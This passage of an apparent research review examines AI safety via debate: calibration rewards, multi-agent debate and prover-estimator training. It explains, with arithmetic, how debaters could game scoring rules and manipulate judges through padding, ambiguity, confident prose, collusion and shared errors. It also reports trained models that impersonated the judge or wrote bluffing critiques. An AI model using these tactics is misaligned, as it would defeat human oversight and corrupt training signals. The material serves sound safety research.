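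Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Telling the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. The error of 0.21 is less than half that of ordinary training, but a judge who took the model's numbers literally would still be badly misled. Damani and colleagues also asked the model the same question many times and added up its confidence in each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. It stayed near 100% on questions like the training ones but rose higher on others. Detecting this kind of overconfidence doesn't require knowing the right answer, just as with the two sides of a debate,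 so a developer could run the same test on the questions that debate is meant for.

### When the penalty backfires

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models learn to answer wrongly when a reward permits it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics and reading questions under different reward rules. When the reward was the Brier or logarithmic score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every question set. By the end of training under such a rule, the model could respond "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

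Doubling the Brier penalty had a subtler effect on a set of reading questions inspired by the one Damani and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues made these questions harder by removing two of the sources at random.

| Questions | Correctness only | Minus Brier score | Minus twice the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

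Accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory, since the doubled penalty makes a deliberate error worthwhile only when the model is less than 50% sure. The doubled penalty did no clear harm on one set of mathematics problems, but on a harder set the model stopped answering correctly altogether. A developer who tests only on easy questions could miss the problem.

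Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this problem. Every safe reward is equivalent to a mixture of the threshold penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, plus a bonus, possibly zero, for right answers. The logarithmic score is safe if its weight is small enough and the stated confidence is capped. A weight of about 0.19 is safe for confidence between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%, and the model trained with this weight kept its accuracy.

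They also propose a reward that penalizes excessive caution lightly and false certainty heavily. It gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that is 98% sure and says 99.99% loses an average of 0.086 points, the same as under the logarithmic score, but it never gains by giving a wrong answer on purpose. This seems well suited to debate, where small exaggerations near certainty can add up over a long argument. In practice, however, the reward lowered accuracy, which the theory doesn't predict. On the harder mathematics set, accuracy on the easiest problems was 33%, compared with 53% under the correctness reward, though the other sets showed only small losses.

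*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this line of work by using both the confidence a model states during its reasoning and its confidence in the final answer. All of these rewards depend on an answer key. If a developer replaced the key with a judge's verdicts, the model would learn to predict those verdicts.

### Agents that cooperate

Other research on confidence comes from multi-agent debate. These agents cooperate, so the results can't show how competing debaters would behave. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, found that when two models disagree, the outcome depends strongly on which one states higher confidence.

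Untrained agents' confidence is a poor guide to who is right. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents answered exam questions before debating them. Over 24,500 answers, they were right only 75% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged 99.5% when they were right and 97.2% when they were wrong.

Debate does little to fix overconfidence and may make it worse. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents built on the small model Ministral averaged 98.1% confidence while debating difficult arithmetic problems but were right only 14.4% of the time. Another model's confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it revised its answers alone, but only 1.4 points higher when it debated. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' confidence after a round of debate correlated at 0.69 with their earlier confidence and only 0.10 with being right. *CRAwDAD*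 (2025) reports that models didn't lose confidence when they defended an answer against criticism, and often gained confidence when they switched to the other model's answer.

Debate can still correct a confident mistake. *CRAwDAD* reports 577 cases in which the first model was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer and the second model persuaded it to drop that answer. The second model's stated confidence may have helped, since more confident arguments tended to persuade the models more. It is unclear whether those arguments were better or the models were responding to the stated confidence itself.

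*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make agents' stated confidence more informative. Suppose two of five agents have the right answer and the other three share a wrong one. If each answer counts equally, the right one gets 40% of the weight. If answers are weighted by confidence, and the two correct agents state 9 out of 10 while the others state 5, the right answer gets 18 of the 33 points, or 55%. If all five state 10, the right answer gets 40% again.

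Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Choi and colleagues had shown that, in a simplified model of debate among identical agents, the average belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. Zhu and colleagues show that it rises if agents weight each answer by its stated confidence and confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. Untrained agents mostly don't meet the second condition.

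They trained versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 and 8 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage used a logarithmic score to reward accurate statements of confidence. This initially failed because the questions were too easy. The model was usually right and usually gave its confidence as 10, so its attempts earned nearly the same reward. Training worked better on questions that the model got right about half the time. On hard questions, the calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Qwen and from 0.26 to 0.17 for Llama, but both were still far from calibrated.

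The second stage trained the agents to revise their answers after seeing the others' reasoning and confidence. The reward combined correctness with the confidence score. During this stage, the agents stopped engaging with one another and wrote only a final answer. The reward did not require discussion, so an agent could earn it by solving the question alone. The confidence score may not have caused this, since correctness had more than three times its weight and would have had the same effect on its own.

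To remedy this, Zhu and colleagues added another reward for phrases that suggest engagement, such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical", and gave it a larger weight than the confidence score. This is crude, because a model can write "I agree" without having considered anything. They call it a heuristic and don't measure whether the agents' reasoning became more responsive.

The trained debate beat majority voting by an average of about one percentage point for Qwen and two and a half for Llama across six sets of questions. Only part of this gain is due to confidence. When Zhu and colleagues gave the agents more varied starting answers, training with the confidence reward raised scores by about two points for Qwen and one for Llama compared with similar training without it.

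It is also possible to correct the numbers afterwards and leave the agents alone. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, combined the confidence of two cooperating agents into a single probability. If the agents agree on an answer and state confidences c₁ and c₂, and their evidence is independent, the probability that the answer is right is

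c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)).

If two agents were each 80% sure of an answer based on independent evidence, together they would justify 94% confidence. Agents that have read each other's arguments, and often share the same training, don't have independent evidence. If the second agent only repeats what the first one knows, confidence in the answer should stay at 80%.

Elahi and colleagues therefore shrink the combined evidence. They convert the combined probability c to log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)), multiply that by a number w between 0 and 1, and convert it back. With w = 1, the two agents at 80% still combine to 94%, while w = 0.5 gives 80%. They choose w using a small set of questions with known answers. In tests with 30 pairs of open models, the combined probabilities were overconfident before shrinking, and shrinking made them substantially better calibrated without changing any answers.

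A judge in an adversarial debate faces the same problem when both debaters accept a subclaim. If they are copies of one model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tested calibration training with models that do compete. They used reinforcement learning to train language models for prover-estimator debate, in which the prover gains by finding errors in the estimator's probabilities. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, which are about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct.

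They began with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, one for each role, and trained them like this:

1. The prover and estimator debate the claim until they reach a subclaim that is simple enough to check.
2. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, check the final claim several times and settle it by majority vote. They stand in for the human judge.
3. After every batch of debates, the estimator trains to reduce its Brier score against the labels these models provide.
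4. After every fifth batch, the prover trains on a reward for exposing the estimator's errors and for arguments that lead to the right answer. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the original model.

The estimator never clearly improved. Its Brier score varied somewhat less than in a comparison run without training, but it still fluctuated and didn't steadily decline. Its accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the KL divergence between the trained prover and the original model stayed almost flat, so the prover had barely changed. Guan and Hou say a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

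Larger models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, did no better. The estimator's Brier score still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days and 200 gigabytes of GPU memory.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. Resolving subclaims like these would provide almost no information about the original answer.

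Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn. They argue that even if an equilibrium rewards honesty, gradual training may never reach it. They say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but that the failure doesn't refute the protocol.

### Was the failure structural?

The general point is right. The theorem describes what happens if each debater comes close to its best strategy, and it leaves open whether training produces such strategies. But the experiment doesn't show that the protocol's incentives caused this particular failure.

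The estimator gives the clearest reason for doubt. In the protocol, its payoff depends on staying consistent across levels and matching the human check at the end. Guan and Hou instead trained it directly on labeled subclaims. The prover's strategy affected which subclaims the estimator saw, but the prover hardly changed. If an estimator can't learn from labels, it has failed at an ordinary prediction task, before the game's incentives have any effect.

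The prover also had little opportunity to learn. It received only 20 updates in a run of 100 rounds, one every five rounds, each with a penalty for changing. This schedule follows the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but 20 updates are too few to tell whether a prover would find a good strategy, a bad one or none. According to the abstract, agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative equilibria, but a prover that stays almost identical to its starting point fits neither description well.

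Guan and Hou list their use of small models as a limitation, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that was well calibrated about its own answers to mathematics problems. That task was easier because the questions were short, the answer key was reliable and the model didn't have to assess another model's loosely worded claims. Size may therefore matter mostly because small models write poor subclaims and struggle with long passages.

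The labels are a more likely cause. Guan and Hou assumed that any person could answer QuALITY questions, and that a strong model could therefore replace a human judge. But a person who can answer the original question may have no good answer to a vague or irrelevant subclaim. Guan and Hou found the resulting rewards noisy and only weakly correlated with correctness. Noisy labels, like mistakes in an answer key, pull honest estimates toward 50%.

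In the run without training, some of the apparently perfect Brier scores came from debates where the estimator hadn't given a valid probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest other ways to get an estimate, such as sampling the model's answer several times or reading the probability it assigns to the word that gives its answer. Either would avoid relying on a small model to write a valid probability.

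The debates were also too shallow to contain the long, branching arguments in which flaws are hard to find, and Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol prevents it. The paper describes two comparison methods, a single model answering directly and an ordinary two-sided debate, but gives no results for either. Results for ordinary debate with the same models and labels would have helped identify the source of the trouble, which was likely the probabilities if ordinary debate worked and the models or labels if it also failed.

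Larger projects have successfully trained models to criticize one another. Li and colleagues point to large-scale mathematics training in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. The Google experiment on mathematics problems also used a critic to keep the judge's verdicts accurate for longer. Neither system has an estimator, but both show that gradual training can produce useful behavior in a game between models.

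Guan and Hou propose a sensible order for further experiments. They would first make sure the labels are stable, then collect coherent subclaims, and then train the estimator on those until it is calibrated. They would train the two models together only after that, and would test for hidden flaws only once joint training worked. The experiments would also support their structural explanation if a calibrated estimator lost its calibration when it faced a prover that was actually learning.

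## How can debaters and judges game the scoring?

Joint training also gives each model time to find ways of raising its reward that the designers overlooked. Debaters trained to persuade a judge have already learned to use style as well as substance. Tricks with stated probabilities have mostly been predicted rather than observed, because hardly anyone has trained competing debaters on a confidence score. But these tricks follow from simple arithmetic, so a developer can check a scoring rule for them before training.

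### Padding with easy claims

Suppose a debater assigns 95% confidence to a false claim. The Brier loss for that claim is 0.90, close to the worst possible. If the debater adds ten obvious truths at 99% confidence each and the developer averages the losses, the average falls to 0.08.

Padding reduces the penalty for exaggerating, because averaging over 11 claims divides every penalty by 11. Honesty still scores better, but exaggerating can become worthwhile if the debater is also rewarded for convincing the judge. A bonus of 0.5 for winning wouldn't make up for a loss of 0.90, but it would more than make up for a loss of 0.08.

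Other ways of combining the scores have their own problems:

| How the developer combines the scores | False claim alone | With ten obvious truths |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Total loss | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total improvement over saying 50% (higher is better) | −0.65 | +1.85 |
| Loss weighted by importance (90% on the false claim) | 0.90 | 0.81 |

If debaters are scored on total loss, padding with obvious truths gains nothing and each extra claim can only add to the loss, so a debater does best by saying as little as possible. Rewarding improvement over a 50% guess strengthens the incentive to pad, because each obvious truth earns a quarter of a point.

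The best fix seems to be weighting each claim by how much the conclusion depends on it. Setting the weights would take no more understanding of the argument than Bob needs in the sensitivity protocol of Li and colleagues. But weighting adds a second dispute, over how important each claim is, which may have no clear answer when the argument rests on many kinds of evidence. The developer must also set the weights before seeing the probabilities. Otherwise, an opponent could put more weight on claims it expects to be false, which would distort the score in the same way as choosing which claims to check.

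### Vague claims and cross-examination

A debater can also avoid a penalty by making a claim that nobody can score. Barnes and colleagues encountered this in a debate about a floating iceberg with a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, making water spill out of the tub. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't change. If it means only the remaining ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't make the water spill. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which half of the argument the opponent attacked.

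When debaters state probabilities, their scores can depend heavily on how an ambiguous claim is read. A debater that gave the claim 95% loses 0.0025 under a reading that makes it true and 0.90 under one that makes it false. The judge can't simply penalize vagueness, because honest debaters are vague too when they have only 250 characters for an argument.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent taken just after the opponent made the claim. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the latest attack.

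For example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and that two of them are "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, it contains only one. The honest debater asks the copy which meaning it intended, then attacks the part of the argument that the answer makes false. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

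In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. With perfect play, debate can then settle any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. Cross-examination also takes almost none of the judge's time, because the questioning happens outside the main debate and the judge sees only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

The remaining weakness is that a debater's copy can evade a question by replying that it is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hope that a debater who refuses to commit to a claim won't be able to use it later, since the opponent can quote the refusal. But they accept that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still work.

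The rules also let the examiner ask a question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it chooses. An honest debater that gives a careless answer 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of giving at least one in ten tries. Showing the judge the most common answer would be fairer. If debaters state probabilities, the examiner should also ask the copy for a probability under each meaning, so there is something definite to score.

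### Retreating to 50%

A debater that believes a claim is 90% likely to be true increases its expected Brier loss by 0.16 if it reports 50% instead. It therefore has no reason to report 50% after investigating the claim, though it may have a reason to avoid investigating in the first place.

Suppose an investigation would move the debater from 50% to either 90% or 10%, reducing its expected loss from 0.25 to 0.09. If the developer penalizes the extra reasoning by more than 0.16, the debater does best by staying at 50%. When the developer averages the loss over 11 claims, any penalty above 0.015 has this effect. Larger rewards for accuracy would fix the problem, but the developer would then have to provide the compute for longer reasoning.

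Debaters can also score better by retreating to a noncommittal estimate when the reference outcome is little better than a coin toss, or when a well-informed opponent chooses which estimate to attack, as can happen to the estimator in prover-estimator debate. When the judge picks a winner, the equivalent is to play for a draw. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws and got results no better than training without an opponent, though they don't say whether debaters had begun to play for draws.

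### Modest numbers and confident prose

A debater can state an honest 60% confidence but write arguments that suggest certainty. If the wording moves the judge to 85%, the debater gains any reward tied to the judge's confidence and loses nothing under the scoring rule, which applies only to the debater's stated number.

Presentation can sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate short detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or keep returning to an early framing of the case. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Longer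 arguments had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any single technique.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and moved none of them in the opposite direction. The result therefore shows the effect of selected manipulations. That is the right test for debaters trained to find them, but it overstates the effect of ordinary bad style. None of the manipulations involved a stated probability.

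Only 30% of the judges who saw a manipulated debate could identify which side it favored. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so recognizing the manipulation may help people resist it.

A developer could have another model rewrite both sides in the same plain style before the judge reads them, though the rewrite might lose or change a substantive point. Alternatively, the developer could ask a separate reader to rate how confident each speech sounds, and score that rating along with the debater's stated confidence. This would penalize debaters whose prose doesn't match their stated confidence, but they could try to fool the separate reader too.

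### Errors that two copies share

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to accept any claim that both debaters agree on, because at least one of them is supposed to be honest. This saves a lot of time but fails when both debaters make the same mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' errors more correlated than people's.

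Suppose two debaters each get 10% of yes-or-no claims wrong. If their errors are independent, they are wrong on about 1% of the claims they agree on. This rises to 6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if their errors are identical.

Rewarding debaters for the difference between their scores removes the gain from padding but doesn't address errors they share. If both debaters assign 99.99% probability to a false claim, the difference is zero and neither has a reason to change its estimate. The developer could audit a random sample of agreed claims and penalize each debater by its own full loss on them. Experts would then have to spend time checking claims that nobody disputes, most of which will be true.

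Using a different model as the opponent should also help. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post about code and logic puzzles, one participant suggests that a critic from the judge's own model family may miss the same errors as the judge. But prover-estimator debate needs debaters with similar knowledge, so a developer using it can't simply swap in an unrelated model.

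Letting the models cooperate makes agreement more common, which can help or hurt the judge's accuracy. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two models look for the point that causes their disagreement, and allow either to change its answer. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. When both models settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call the "agreement trap", the judge almost always accepts that answer.

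Jiang and colleagues also offer a proof that cooperation beats debate for weak judges if the models are reasonably calibrated. But the proof as printed measures calibration against the answer each model picks, so a model that was always certain of the wrong answer would get a perfect score. If we measure against the right answer instead, the key step works, and a model's error rate is at most four times its Brier score. A model with a score of 0.05 would be wrong at most 20% of the time. The results also assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, so they don't cover models trained to win.

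Kenton and colleagues note that misaligned models could also collude to fool the judge, and that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They propose starting debate training before the models are misaligned enough to collude.

### Shortcuts for judges

Liu and colleagues paid human judges $4.50 for about 15 minutes of work, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. Raising one's accuracy from 50% to 75% was therefore worth 12.5 cents, the base pay for about 25 seconds. A judge who cared only about money would skim and pick whichever side was easier to follow. Liu and colleagues set a minimum time for each speech and excluded people who read faster than 400 words a minute. This kept judges from skipping the text but couldn't make them think about it. Larger bonuses would, but they cost more and require an answer key.

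Speaking order affected judges' accuracy more than the manipulations did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Other judges may favor the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time. With simultaneous turns, however, neither side can answer the other's last statement.

Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest a checklist that makes judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding. The checklist seems worth testing, although careful judges may simply be more likely to mention physical evidence.

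Judges have a reason to hedge when a developer punishes single bad results. Suppose the developer dismisses any judge whose Brier loss on one debate exceeds 0.5. A judge who gives the wrong side 71% or more will lose the job, so a cautious judge never goes above 70%. If the judge's probability also sets the debaters' rewards, hedging weakens the training signal. If a judge is 90% confident in one side but reports 60%, the gap between the two debaters' rewards falls from 80 points to 20. Assessing judges on their average over many debates removes the reason to hedge, but bad judges then keep their jobs for longer.

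The per-round penalty that Michael and colleagues used has the opposite problem, since it encourages overconfident judges to stop too soon. Fixing the number of rounds removes the choice of when to stop, but judges then have to read rounds that add nothing.

### What debaters learned in training

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment on mathematics problems, a model quickly found such weaknesses. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. When Alice trained without an opponent, she learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions did this. The judge never changed, but its replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and its checking became superficial.

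With Bob as an opponent, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still skipped steps. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him, and 77.3% when the researchers trained her directly on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. With Bob, her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

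Bob, however, learned to manipulate the judge by writing in bold and capitals and claiming that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Early in training he often conceded that her solution was right, but by the end he rarely did, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct answers. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew long, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy fell sharply.

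Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented the collapse, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that Bob may not have room to explain a subtle error. He also has trouble persuading the judge of the truth. He learned to classify solutions accurately when they trained him on the answer key, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), where debate training made judge hacking worse. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as one of the judges. The proposed solutions became more accurate, and with the weaker judge they were more accurate than when a single model argued alone, though less accurate than with training on the answer key. But the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly,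 and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In four-turn debates, the critic would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

Solutions can improve even while the judge gets worse. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted. A developer who keeps only the solution, as Kenton and colleagues do, may therefore be able to tolerate a dishonest critic. Relying on this is risky, because the remaining advantage for correct solutions could also disappear.

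The two experiments' results are more alike than their conclusions. In both, an unrestricted critic learned to exploit the judge. The main difference is that Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques, though they also used stronger models and harder problems. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing critiques that the other side can show to be baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. There is little evidence yet that either remedy works.

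It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues, in *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), simulated training by generating several responses and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Optimizing the critic as well as the proposer made no clear difference, while adding rounds made the judge harder to hack. But Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic. The results may differ because Kenton's method can teach a model behavior it almost never showed before, while picking the best of several responses can't.

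Neither the Google experiment nor the one by Wells and colleagues scored debaters on their stated confidence. Kenton and colleagues' fractional reward measures only how consistently the judge sides with Alice.

A confidence score might have restrained Bob. Suppose the developer asked him for the probability that Alice's answer was wrong and scored his forecast against the answer key. With Alice right 75% of the time, saying 99% in every debate would give him an average Brier loss of 0.74, compared with 0.19 for always saying 25%. If the developer scored his forecast against the judge's votes instead, Bob would do best by predicting how likely his bluffing was to persuade the judge.

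### When the judge is wrong in a pattern

A developer can average out random mistakes by asking more judges or repeating the debate, but this doesn't remove mistakes that all judges make. These shared mistakes are especially dangerous in recursive debate because a debater can steer the argument toward them.

Suppose the judge is wrong about 2% of basic claims. If the debate ends at a random claim, the risk of a wrong ruling is 2%. If a dishonest debater can choose among 100 unrelated claims, the judge has an 87% chance of being wrong about at least one. As Carro and colleagues report, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win this way. They therefore consider it crucial to test judges on the worst claims a debater could reach, since a judge with high average accuracy can still be wrong about those claims.

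Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all possible questions, and whenever the judge is asked a marked question, Bob chooses the answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up under this much error.

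For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case is a majority vote over 19 judgments that all support her, Bob can reverse ten of them and win. With 21 judgments, she would win because 11 would still support her. Alice therefore needs more independent support than in an ordinary debate, and Bob can defeat any true claim that rests on a few crucial judgments.

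The proposal also depends on which questions the developer uses to measure people's error rate. People may be reliable on ordinary questions but not on the strange ones that trained debaters learn to ask. In that case, a low error rate on ordinary questions gives little protection.

Bob also can't write out a list of every question he would mark. Irving suggests cross-examination, with a saved copy of Bob answering whether he would mark each question. The developer can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy has to work out much of its strategy before the debate begins, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

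A commenter asked how anyone could choose ε without an answer key, and pointed out that the questions relevant to any one topic may be such a tiny share of the total that Bob can mark them all. Irving replied that for some questions, a larger team with more time could provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he would raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This is practical, but it sets ε by how much the system can tolerate while still making useful progress, and people's real error rate could be higher.

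### Do varied juries help?

Voudouris and colleagues argue that a varied jury could make judge hacking harder. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the classic case for juries, which is that many people voting together can outperform one person under suitable conditions. The most important condition here is that the jurors don't share their mistakes. If each juror is wrong about 2% of claims, the chance that a debater can find at least one winning falsehood among 100 claims is:

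| Jury | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 87% | 87% |
| Three judges, majority vote | 11% | 87% |
| Five judges, majority vote | 0.8% | 87% |

AI judges seem closer to the right-hand column. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-judge jury that could be formed from its five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. Choosing models that err on different questions might work better, but the developer would need to know in advance where each one errs.

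Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury on the same scientific topics as their single judges. Human juries did best when each vote was weighted by the juror's confidence, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the methods reliably improved the accuracy of AI juries, and increasing the panel from three to seven judges didn't help. When jurors were copies of one model and most shared a false belief, majority voting preserved the error, as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted.

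Discussion among similar AI jurors made things worse. Jurors in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even when those with correct answers had been more confident. In varied panels, minority jurors gave up wrong answers more often. However, Carro and colleagues varied both the models and their personas, so the benefit could come from either. They also didn't test voting without discussion in varied panels.

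Weighting votes by confidence also lets a debater win by making a few jurors very confident instead of persuading a majority. On a 100-point scale, one juror at 90 outweighs two opposing jurors at 40. The developer can weight jurors by their past calibration instead, but that again requires questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for fixed statements and couldn't search for claims that the jury judged poorly, so their experiment doesn't show how well a jury would judge debates against debaters trained to find such claims.
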